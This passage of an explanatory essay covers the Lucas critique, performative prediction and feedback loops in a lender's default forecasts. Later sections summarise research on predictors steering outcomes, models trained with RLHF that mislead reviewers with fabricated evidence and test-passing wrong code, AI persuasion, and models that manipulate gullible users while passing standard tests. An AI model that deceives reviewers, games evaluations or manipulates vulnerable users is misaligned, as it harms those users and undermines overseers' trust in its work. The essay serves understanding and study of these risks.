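where *r* is the annual cost of capital, δ the share of a machine that wears out each year, *p* the chance that a credit now in force continues next year, and *q* the chance that one begins next year if there is none now. Lucas took *r* as 0.14 and δ as 0.15. For a credit that firms expect to be permanent and had not expected to be introduced, *p* is 1, *q* is 0 and the expression equals 0.29. For one that lasts a year and returns after five years on average, *p* is 0, *q* is 0.2 and it equals 1.31, about 4.5 times as much. The ratio would probably be smaller if firms took longer than a year to adjust, as Lucas acknowledged.

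Experiments can mislead in the same way. If the lender cuts its interest rate for a three-month trial, and customers know the cut will end, some will borrow now instead of next year. The trial would then overstate the effect of a permanent cut.

Lucas also explained why the models' good forecasting record did not answer his criticism. Forecasters regularly re-estimated their equations and shifted them to cancel recent errors. He compared this to a model in which θ drifts at random, so that forecasts for the next quarter can be accurate while uncertainty grows without limit for forecasts further ahead. A lender that retrains its network every month could similarly have an excellent forecasting record that was no guide to the effects of a new late fee.

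The argument doesn't establish how much behaviour will change in a particular case. Lucas thought people would usually adapt slowly, and Keynesian economists later disputed how much his critique explained about the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. Some regularities may hardly depend on the lender's rules. For example, a borrower who loses her job will struggle to repay, however long the grace period is.

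### What opacity adds

With an explicit model, people can sometimes work out how a regularity will change. In Lucas's example, households base their spending on an estimate of long-run income, which they get by averaging past incomes. The noisier their incomes are, the less weight they should give to the latest payment. If the government starts sending random one-off supplements, an economist can calculate the new weight from a formula. Lucas therefore called forecasts that kept the old weight "correctibly incorrect".

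The lender's old scorecard could also be corrected. If it had a line that took off 40 points for paying more than 10 days late, an employee would know to change the 10 to 20 when the grace period changed. The network may have encoded the same threshold across thousands of weights, mixed with signs of trouble that have nothing to do with the fee. Its engineers can't tell which of the patterns it learned depend on the old rules. Testing on held-out customers won't reveal them, because those customers also lived under the old rules, and retraining has to wait a year or two until enough loans made under the new rules have had time to default.

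The engineers could still move each payment in a customer's history by a few days and see whether the forecast jumps at day 11. They would find the dependence on the late fee because somebody already suspected it, but they would miss dependencies nobody thought to test.

### Explicit models can be wrong too

An economist who can read a model's assumptions may still have chosen the wrong ones. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that the method Lucas and Thomas Sargent recommended is itself vulnerable to the Lucas critique. One explanation is that people who form expectations about policy should also expect governments to change it from time to time, so a model that treats each new policy as permanent gets their expectations wrong. Lucas saw no hope of accurately forecasting the effects of improvised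 tax changes, because nobody could say what rule firms thought the government was following.

Economic models can also fail when nobody has changed a policy. Liang describes how she and Drew Fudenberg tested the simple theory that people choose their first move in a game by picking the best reply to an opponent who moves at random. The theory had predicted existing laboratory data very well. They trained an algorithm to find games where it was likely to fail, had people play those games, and found that the theory predicted their moves badly. The earlier experiments had made the theory look more general than it was.

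So the Lucas critique is a reason to distrust the network under new rules, but it doesn't by itself show that an economist's model deserves more trust. That depends on how the two compare when people test them outside the setting they were developed in.

### Models in new settings

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared economic models with black boxes on data from 14 papers. The data covered 44 groups of experimental participants, who had stated the sure amount they would accept in place of a gamble with two possible prizes. The economic models were expected utility, with one parameter for risk aversion, and prospect theory, with up to four parameters, which also allows for people misjudging probabilities. The black boxes were a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and kernel regression, which gives the most weight to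 similar gambles.

When the researchers trained and tested on the same group, both black boxes beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, but the margin was small. Prospect theory's error averaged 1.06 times the random forest's. They then trained each model on one group, tested it on another, and divided its error by the lowest error of any of their methods fitted directly to the second group. A ratio of 1 means that the transferred model predicted as well as the best of those methods. The black boxes often transferred well, but their worst results were much worse than the economic models'. Across pairs of groups, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the ratio were 1.02 and 2.62 for prospect theory, and 1.02 and 6.42 for the random forest.

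Andrews and colleagues traced most of the gap to differences in the gambles. In 30 of the groups, each from a different country, participants had faced almost exactly the same 27 gambles, and the models' ranges of transfer error were indistinguishable among these groups. To show why new gambles matter, the researchers suppose that the only training case is an even chance of $10 or nothing, which people value at $3. A decision tree trained on it predicts $3 for every gamble. An expected utility model fitted to the same case gives an estimate of risk aversion, so it predicts a little under $11 for a gamble that pays $20 one time in ten and $10 otherwise. The data had a milder version of this problem, since the two prizes never varied in three of the groups. After training on one of those three, the forest's error was on average about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times after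 training on any other group.

This result is encouraging for economic models when a lender offers loans unlike its past ones, such as ten-year loans when all its past loans ran for three years. It is less relevant to the Lucas critique, which concerns people who respond differently to the same situation. The country samples come closest to that case, and the economic models had no advantage there. They might have had one if the researchers had known why the countries differed and adjusted the parameters to match, as Lucas recommended.

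The scope is also narrow because the black boxes were not neural networks, and the gap shrank when the researchers trained on three groups instead of one. They assume that the training and test settings are interchangeable draws from one population of settings, and note that the periods before and after a policy change are unlikely to satisfy this assumption. Liang cites a study by Gechter and colleagues that is closer to a policy decision. It found that economic models gave better recommendations than black boxes about cash transfers in new contexts. Liang cautions that more evidence is needed to know how widely such results hold.

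### Does demand fall when the price rises?

Foundation models, which are trained on a very broad range of data before being applied to particular tasks, might be expected to extrapolate better. The evidence so far is mixed, and it comes from tests that did not involve prices or policies. Centaur did well when the spaceships in an experiment's story were replaced with magic carpets, but the network trained on orbits had not learned the physics it needed for new problems.

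Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*, tested two foundation models for tables of data, TabPFN and Mitra. The data were Swiss travellers' stated choices among train, car and a proposed new line, real trips in London, and choices among three wearable devices. When the training data included other choices by the same Swiss travellers, Mitra predicted 77.7% of choices correctly and a logit model like McFadden's predicted 63.6%. For travellers who were not in the training data, the figures were 69.8% and 64.8%, so nearly two thirds of Mitra's lead depended on training data from the same people.

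The researchers also ran an audit that needs no access to a model's weights. They raised the price of one option slightly, kept everything else the same, and checked whether the model gave that option a lower probability. A logit with a negative price coefficient always passes. On the wearables, TabPFN passed in 41% of cases and Mitra in 46%, though TabPFN passed in 96% on the Swiss data. In a separate test with a 10% price rise, the foundation models predicted higher total demand for the option whose price rose in 4 of 14 scenarios. The predictions differed most for one of the wearables, where TabPFN predicted a gain of 4.4 percentage points in market share and the logit predicted a loss of 4.8.

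A lender could run the same audit by raising the interest rate on a loan and checking that the predicted risk of default does not fall. Failing the audit is good evidence that a model is unsafe for setting prices, but a model that predicted a hundredth of the true effect would still pass, because the audit checks only the direction of the response. Somebody also has to know the right direction, which can be hard to tell, since buyers sometimes take a high price as a sign of quality. A lender that did not already expect phone calls to help would see nothing wrong with the network's forecasts about them.

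### A foundation model inside a logit

Wang and colleagues propose a way to keep much of the foundation model's accuracy while making sure that it passes. The proposal adds a second term to the score from which a logit calculates the probability of option *k*:

$$V_k = \beta \cdot x_k + g_k(q)$$

The first term is the ordinary logit, where *x*ₖ contains price, travel time and other features, and β contains their coefficients. In the second term, *q* is the list of probabilities that the foundation model assigns to the options, and *g* is a small neural network that turns them into a correction. The researchers first fit β alone, forcing the coefficients on price and time to be negative. They then freeze β and fit *g*.

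If *q* stays fixed when a price changes, only the first term changes, so raising an option's price must reduce demand for it. The trade-off between money and time also stays the same as in the logit, at about 92 Swiss francs per hour for the Swiss travellers. For people not in the training data, the combined model was 1.5 to 6.8 percentage points more accurate than the logit, and at worst 1 percentage point less accurate than the foundation model alone.

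Freezing β matters because *q* already contains information about prices. If researchers fit the two terms together, part of the price effect can move into the correction without changing any prediction, so there is no way to tell from the data how to divide the effect between them. When the researchers tried this, the price coefficient shrank to between a quarter and about a third of its former size on the two travel datasets and roughly doubled on the wearables data.

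The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if *q* keeps the value it had at the old price. The foundation model then contributes nothing to the direction of the response or to the trade-offs. When they recomputed *q* at the new price, the predicted responses on the Swiss data became 2.6 to 8.3 times as large, and for driving in London the combined model usually predicted that a higher cost would increase demand. They have no validated rule for how much *q* should change with the price. Their benchmark was the logit's own response, so the tests don't show which predicted response is closer to what travellers would do after a real price rise.

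The combined model also has the logit's mistakes. With *q* fixed, it predicts that when train fares rise, the passengers who leave the train will switch to the other options in proportion to those options' existing shares. This is the same assumption that causes the red bus/blue bus problem. If the logit gives the wrong value for an hour of travel time, the correction can't fix it.

*Teaching Economics to the Machines* takes a looser approach. It trains a network first on data simulated from an economic model and then on real data, which can override the theory where it is wrong. This network priced financial options substantially better than either the economic model or a network trained only on real data. But because the real data can override the theory, the direction of the network's responses is not guaranteed.

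Forcing a coefficient to have the right sign also does not turn P(*y* | *x*) into P(*y* | do(*x*)). Suppose the lender fits a logit to its call log and requires that calls never raise the predicted risk of default. Phoned borrowers default more often in the records, so the best fit that obeys the rule sets the effect of a call to zero. The model passes the audit, but the manager still stops the calls because they cost money and appear to do nothing.

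## Predictions that change the behaviour they predict

The lender uses the network's forecasts to set interest rates, and higher rates make loans harder to repay. A customer who is forecast to be likely to default may therefore default partly because of the forecast. The Lucas critique concerned people who respond to a new policy, and each new version of the network is a new policy because it changes how the lender sets rates.

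A prediction is performative if using it changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a mathematical framework for such predictions. Its examples include traffic forecasts that alter traffic, and crime forecasts that send police to places where their presence may deter crime.

### Stable and optimal models

The usual theory of training assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. Write θ for the model's weights and 𝒟(θ) for the distribution of customers and outcomes that results when the lender uses a model with those weights. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

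$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here *Z* is one customer's record and outcome, and ℓ is the loss. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A stable model is the best one for the data that it produced itself:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

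If the lender retrains a stable model on the latest outcomes, it gets the same model back. But a different model might have produced different outcomes and had a lower loss on them.

Suppose a group of customers have identical records, so they all get the same default forecast *p*. The lender charges them more interest when *p* is higher, which causes more of them to default, and their actual default rate is 0.05 + 0.6*p*. Before the lender used forecasts, these customers paid the standard interest rate and 5% of them defaulted. A network trained on those records forecasts 5%, the lender raises their interest rate a little, and 8% default. Retraining moves the forecast to 8%, and then 9.8% default. With further retraining, the forecast rises by smaller steps towards 12.5%, where it would equal the default rate.

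The forecast is now calibrated, but 7.5 of the 12.5 percentage points arose only because the lender acted on it. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would reveal no problem. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* therefore warns that a streak of true predictions can be faulty if the predictions made themselves true.

The calibrated forecast is also not the most accurate one. If a share *a* of customers default, the expected squared error of a forecast *p* is

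$$a(1-a) + (a-p)^2$$

At 12.5% this is 0.109. If the network forecast 0% instead, the customers would pay the standard rate, 5% would default, and the error would be only 0.05. No other forecast does better, although this one is wrong about one customer in twenty. (Log loss penalises a default at 0% without limit, so under log loss the best forecast would be about 2%.)

In this example, the most accurate forecast leads to the fewest defaults only by coincidence. Suppose the lender withdraws a small firm's credit line whenever the forecast exceeds 50%, and that 10% of firms default if they keep their credit line and 95% default if they lose it. Forecasts of 10% and 95% are then both stable and calibrated. The 95% forecast leads to far more defaults, but its expected squared error is lower (0.0475, compared with 0.09) because outcomes are easier to predict when nearly every firm defaults.

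### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The number ε limits how far the data can move when the weights change by a given amount. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the weights or the data change, and γ is the least curvature the loss can have. For squared error and a single forecast, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the default rate by less than one point. In the interest rate example, the default rate rises by 0.6 points. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to 12.5% by 0.6, shrinking it from 7.5 points to 4.5 and then 2.7.

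When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. The lender's shaky borrowers default 15% of the time without a phone call and 12% with one. Suppose the lender phones only groups whose forecast is above 13%. A forecast of 15% triggers the calls, the default rate falls to 12%, and retraining lowers the forecast to 12%. The calls then stop, the default rate returns to 15%, and retraining raises the forecast to 15% again. No stable forecast exists, because the lender's response changes abruptly at 13%.

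The theorem also requires the loss to have a single valley as a function of the model's weights, and a neural network's loss generally doesn't. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the problem so that the data depend on the network's predictions rather than its weights. This makes sense for the lender, because reordering the network's units can change the weights without changing any forecast, and so can't affect customers. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reports that retraining can reach stability for neural networks too.

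Convergence does not guarantee a low loss, however. Perdomo and colleagues put an upper bound on the distance between stable and optimal models, but in the interest rate example the bound is 1.2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where methods for finding stable models converge to the model with the highest performative risk. To minimise that risk directly, the lender would need to know how customers respond to its forecasts, which Perdomo and colleagues generally expect operators not to know.

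### Borrowers who adapt to the model

Borrowers can also respond to a model by changing the data it receives, like the gamblers who switch to cash. Researchers call this problem strategic classification. Perdomo and colleagues show that it is a special case of performative prediction, in which 𝒟(θ) describes borrowers after they have adapted their records.

In their credit-scoring simulation, borrowers want a lower risk score but pay a cost that grows with the square of any change they make. The best response is to change a record *x* to

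$$x' = x - \varepsilon\theta$$

where θ contains the weights the model puts on the features that borrowers can change. Suppose each open credit card adds 0.5 to the risk score and ε is 2. Every borrower then closes one card. If the lender doubles the weight, they each close two. Closing cards does not help anyone repay, so the default rate stays the same while the scores fall.

Because everyone in this model closes the same number of cards, the lender could repair its scores by adding a constant. Real borrowers differ in how much they know and what they are able to change. If only the well-informed ones close their cards, the number of cards becomes a worse guide to risk, and adding a constant can't restore the lost information. The simulation started from real credit data, but a formula determined the borrowers' reactions, so it is not evidence of how strongly people respond.

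Company filings provide some evidence of this effect. In 2011 researchers published a list of words that count as negative in finance, and investors' software came to rely on it. Companies that expected software to read their filings then reduced their use of those words relative to near-synonyms that were not on the list.

An opaque network may be harder to game than a published scorecard because outsiders don't know what raises a score. But applicants can still find out by trial and error, and the lender's engineers may not notice which of the network's patterns have stopped working. Some responses are welcome, since a borrower who pays off a debt to improve her score also becomes less risky.

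### Would a predictor steer?

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 short story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, is about whether a predictor might come to favour forecasts because of their effects, which none of the feedback loops so far involves. A company builds a general forecasting machine and its staff argue about the consequences. An intern points out that if the machine forecasts a rise in share prices, they will rise, so several different forecasts might each come true and the machine will have to end up with one of them. A mathematician replies that training only moves forecasts towards what happened, and might cycle between forecasts without ever finding a self-fulfilling one. An economist compares the machine to a market in which traders can profit by causing the events they have bet on. Demski did not intend any of the characters to be entirely right.

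Stuart Armstrong, who works on the safety of such systems, has argued that a self-confirming forecast may have little to do with what would have happened without it. If a forecast of zero profit persuades a company's owners to close it, the forecast comes true even if the company was healthy. Small differences in how people react can also change the result a lot. If the default rate in the interest rate example were 0.05 + 0.9*p*, retraining would settle at 50% rather than 12.5%, although only 5% of customers would default at the standard rate. Armstrong accepts that most real outcomes are less sensitive to forecasts than this.

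For a predictor to be steering, it isn't enough that its forecasts affect outcomes and that the lender retrains it on the results. Some forecasts must also make outcomes easier to predict, and whatever process shapes the predictor must reward it for that. Ordinary training seems not to. In the original interest rate example, the full effect of a small change in *p* on the expected squared error is

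$$\frac{d\,PR}{dp} = 2(p-a) + 0.6(1-2p)$$

The term 2(*p* − *a*) comes from the gap between the forecast and the default rate, and 0.6(1 − 2*p*) comes from the forecast's influence on default. Training on recorded outcomes treats those outcomes as fixed, so it uses only the first term and stops at 12.5%. The lender therefore reaches a self-fulfilling forecast through retraining without aiming for one. Using both terms would push the forecast down to 0%, which has less than half the error.

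Demski makes a related argument in *Partial Agency* about influence from one case to the next. Suppose the network could make a later customer easier to predict by making a slightly worse forecast for an earlier one. Training would weaken the weights that made the earlier forecast worse. The more accurate later forecast would strengthen whichever weights produced it, and these need not be the ones that made the customer easier to predict. Training could therefore strengthen other parts of the network without weakening them for the earlier error, and these would tend to displace the parts that made the earlier forecast worse.

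Demski presents this as a rough intuition rather than a proof, and it has exceptions. The same weights might both exert the influence and exploit it. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection because it trains a system to maximise reward over time and gives earlier actions credit for later rewards. The researcher Wei Dai objected that a sufficiently capable system might lower its loss on the current case by tampering with the computer that calculates the loss. A network that has seen only bank records is very unlikely to learn how to do that.

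### Experiments on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learning programs exploit their influence on their own data. An incentive is hidden if a program could improve its performance in some way but does not learn to do so. They wanted to know which changes to training would reveal the incentive.

In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if its forecast for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. The program can therefore make its next forecast easier by making a bad one now. Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never did this, as one would expect from Demski's argument.

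Adding population-based training changed the result. This method trains many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often made the bad forecast. Programs that had made their own task easier had lower losses when the programs were compared, so they were more likely to be copied.

Selection among programs was one cause, and the learning method was another. In another test, a program played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its reward in the current round but raised it in the next, and the researchers set the program to value only the current round. A program using a standard method called Q-learning still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It seldom changed its move, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too. The earlier cooperation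 raised its reward, but the program attributed the reward to its current move.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that predicts which article a user will click. In the simulation, showing a type of article increases users' interest in it, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster too. In typical runs, only one type of user remained at the end. The extra change appeared only once accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that weaker recommenders could not exploit the incentive.

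The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so even the ordinary recommender caused some. They found that selection can increase it, but they did not measure how much real recommenders change their users. Still, many companies select models in a similar way. Suppose the lender runs 20 versions of its network in different regions and each quarter replaces the four with the highest losses. A version whose forecasts drive unpredictable borrowers to other lenders will have an easier population to predict, and the lender will copy it. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if every network was trained by ordinary gradient descent.

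Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that if one program made its environment easier to predict, another would benefit. This worked well in the simple tests, except in some cases with small populations, but not for the recommender. The lender could compare its versions on the same customers, but it would also have to ensure that no version had influenced who those customers were.

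### Scoring forecasts that nobody used

A more direct remedy is to score a predictor only when nobody has acted on its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed this for an AI system that does nothing except answer questions. Occasionally, at random, an automatic process hides the system's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer. Otherwise people read the answer, and the system's reward is zero whatever happens. If *E* is the event that the answer stays hidden, *F* the quantity in question and *o* the answer, the reward is

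$$R = I_E\,S(F, o)$$

where *I*ᴱ is 1 when the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a score, such as negative squared error, that is highest on average when *o* is the expected value of *F*. The best answer is then the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads it. As *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains, the system has no incentive to influence the world, because events that follow a published answer can't affect its reward.

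The drawback is that the answer describes what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When they published a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For a company that would otherwise have made a profit of 6, the network forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8.

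A warning should often predict what would happen if nobody acted on it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that a forecast of a risk should ideally lead people to make it false. For example, a lender deciding whom to phone wants to know who would default without a call, and it shouldn't count the forecast as a failure if the call prevents the default.

To use the method, the lender could pick 1% of its loans at random, charge the standard interest rate on them and ignore the forecasts. A model trained on these loans would forecast 5% for the customers in the first example. But with 100,000 loans a year, the lender would get only 1,000 usable cases, with perhaps 50 defaults, and would have to lend to some people it would rather refuse. It would also have to keep other forecasts out of these decisions. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if people ask a second system whenever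 the first system's answer is hidden, the first may predict outcomes that the second has influenced.

The 5% forecast applies only at the standard interest rate. If the lender also varied the rate at random among these loans, it could estimate how the rate affects default and take that into account when setting rates.

Another option is to change the scoring rule. When an outcome has only two possible values and the forecast's influence on it is limited, a suitable rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a self-confirming one. This is impossible in general with three or more possible outcomes. With a suitable rule, the lender's best-scoring forecast would move from 0% to about 12.5%. This would improve calibration but not the customers' chances.

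### Conditioning a predictor

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) suggests choosing the situation that a predictor makes predictions about. The paper treats large language models as predictors of what a set of "cameras" would record, where the camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. Giving the model a piece of text conditions it, so that it predicts what would follow if that text had appeared. For example, an operator worried about self-fulfilling forecasts could give the model a report that a lender had stopped using forecasts to set interest rates, and ask for the loan default figures that followed.

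The operator wouldn't have to withhold any forecasts or make any loans at random. But the approach assumes that the model always gives its best prediction and never chooses an output to make later predictions easier. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to be easier to achieve than other training goals because prediction is a simple objective. They also warn that knowing only that a model was trained on prediction isn't enough to use it safely, because it might do anything in unfamiliar situations. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues are a reason to check how a particular model was trained and selected before making the assumption.

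Operators are also limited to conditioning the model on observations, not facts, so the model has to infer what kind of world would have produced the report it is given. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of telling a model that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while one with data showing that he grew up there might infer an earthquake. A report that the lender had abandoned its forecasts could similarly suggest a scandal or a financial crisis, either of which might affect the default figures. The operator can add details to rule out such explanations, but only the ones the operator has thought of. The report might also look like something an AI system wrote, and Hubinger and colleagues see a serious danger that a model may predict another AI's output without its operators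 knowing.

The lender's present network outputs only the chance of default, so an engineer can change its inputs but can't use it to examine a different lending policy. With a model that predicts a customer's whole transaction history, the engineer could write a low interest rate into the customer's record and see what payments the model predicts. But the lender gave low rates mostly to customers it already considered safe, so the prediction could mislead the engineer just as the call log misled the manager.

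## When the model has also learned its reviewers

A model that learns how people behave may also learn what its reviewers approve of. It may then be able to get their approval for bad proposals.

Kumar and Garrabrant made this argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagine a highly capable AI system that designs mass transit for a new city. Its engineers first try it on data from an invented city, then on more outlandish data. The designs look reasonable, and the system supplies arguments and figures to support them. Kumar and Garrabrant think the engineers should be slower to trust these designs if the system contains a model of people. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

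1. Reviewers with limited time and information can judge only whether a design looks good to them, and some designs that look good are bad.
2. A system that models people can learn what looks good to them as well as what makes transit work.
3. If people select the system for producing designs they approve of, it will tend towards what looks good wherever the two differ.
4. A good-looking design from such a system is therefore weaker evidence of a good design.

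Suppose 10% of the designs a system might propose are good, and 90% of those look good to the reviewers. If 10% of the bad ones also look good, then out of 1,000 designs the reviewers will approve 90 good ones and 90 bad ones, so an approved design is good half the time. If the system can make 60% of its bad designs look good, reviewers who are just as careful can approve 540 bad ones along with the 90 good ones, so an approved design is good only one time in seven.

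A system's knowledge of its reviewers doesn't always make their approval less informative overall. If the second system also understood transit well enough that 40% of its designs were good, the reviewers would approve 360 good designs and 360 bad ones, and the chance that an approved design was good would return to one half. The effect depends on how much the system knows about what is good compared with what looks good, which is how Kumar and Garrabrant state their claim.

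Kumar and Garrabrant say that modelling people makes independent audits harder, meaning checks whose errors the system has not learned to anticipate. They describe the problem as higher mutual information (a measure of how much one thing reveals about another) between the system's outputs and the reviewers' judgement. This isn't quite the right measure, because an excellent engineer's designs also reveal a lot about what excellent reviewers will say. The harm comes from the system learning the reviewers' mistakes. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the problem to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes her mark a worse measure of what she knows.

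The third step matters most for the lender. Training fits its default network to repayments, and the loan officers' opinions never enter the loss function. Even if the network encoded a great deal about the officers, training would not reward it for using that knowledge to get their approval. However, a reporter that learns from the officers' marks may become an evaluation simulator.

A weaker form of selection remains even without such marks. If the engineers reject a version whose outputs look odd, fix it and try again, they are selecting for versions that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They consider it less worrying than selection inside training, which happens far more often.

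They also worry about ordinary programming mistakes. A sign error in a system meant to solve puzzles will make it fail at puzzles, but the same error in a system meant to satisfy people could make it pursue whatever they most dislike. A system with a good psychological model of its operators could also more easily manipulate them or hide what it was doing.

### Persuasion in conversation

Experiments on persuasion show that current AI systems can change what people think and do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four preregistered studies with 6,923 participants, run by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, among others. In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system arguing for it, and then rated their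 agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
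| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their conversations. In the fourth study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control conversation, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

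These effects faded. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. After about four and a half months, they could not detect any effect on new donations.

The AI probably didn't win by modelling each listener better. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. They think its advantage came from making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when constrained. The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only about five and did as well as the constrained AI.

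This is weak evidence for Kumar and Garrabrant's second premise, because the researchers had instructed the AI to provide information, a strategy they already knew to be persuasive. The AI did not have to discover that information persuades people. But the result is bad news for anyone reviewing a long proposal full of supporting facts. Participants were hardly better than chance at telling when their partner was making things up, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

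### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing the argument itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually by using an automatic score that imitates their ratings. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after training, without being told which were which.

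Training made people approve of the answers more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The reviewers' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted, rose in every case:

| Task and training signal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, score imitating judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, score imitating general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
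| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

This is the same quantity that rose from 10% to 60% in the transit example. With the other figures from that example, the rise for programs would lower the chance that an approved design is good from about 25% to 17%. The reviewers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort.

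After training, the question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that reviewers found hard to follow, so they relied on running three to five tests of their own. Its wrong programs could pass all of these tests, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first.

In the programming experiment, no reviewer marked the model's work during training. The researchers had noticed that people check programs with a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model could have learned to pass those tests without representing anything about people. A system can therefore exploit its reviewers' mistakes without a model of the reviewers if its training rewards work that those mistakes would let through, so removing models of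 people would not prevent this.

### Singling out susceptible users

A system that does learn about individuals can treat them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In a therapy-like setting, some users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and rated the model highly when they got it. Others preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with background about the user, and for the first group this suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

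Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model, presumably because the tests did not contain the cues that set off the behaviour. The effect reportedly did not depend on telling the model that these users were gullible.

The experiment shows that average behaviour can be a poor guide when a model distinguishes between people. A lender that checked 100 random conversations with a customer-service chatbot would have a 13% chance of seeing none of the affected 2%. This check is still much better than a standard test that never triggers the behaviour, provided whoever reads the conversations recognises a bad one. Another language model generated the experiment's ratings, so the results don't show how many real users would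 reward harmful advice.

### Reviewers who are on guard

None of these studies tested experts who knew that a system might be trying to get past them and had enough time to investigate. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the experts were the persuaders. They talked to online survey participants, who had no duty to find mistakes and were discussing policies on which reasonable people disagree. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less), but knowing more about a policy is very different from auditing a loan portfolio.

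Wen and colleagues' reviewers had a task more like the lender's. They were experienced readers or programmers who earned more for correct judgements, but they had only three minutes per question and ten per program. A risk committee could spend a week on a proposed lending rule, ask for the data behind it and test it on old loans, which should catch many of the errors that Wen's reviewers missed. But the models in that study were small, and a stronger system might make errors that take longer than a week to find. Wen and colleagues leave open how their results would change with more or less capable reviewers.

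### Keeping people out of the model

Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more research on powerful systems that don't model people. They suggested favouring work that makes models of people less likely to arise, for instance by training in virtual worlds instead of on human text and video. They also wanted safety methods that don't depend on human judgement, such as automatic measures of a system's side effects. They listed several reasons why this would be difficult and did not claim to have settled the matter.

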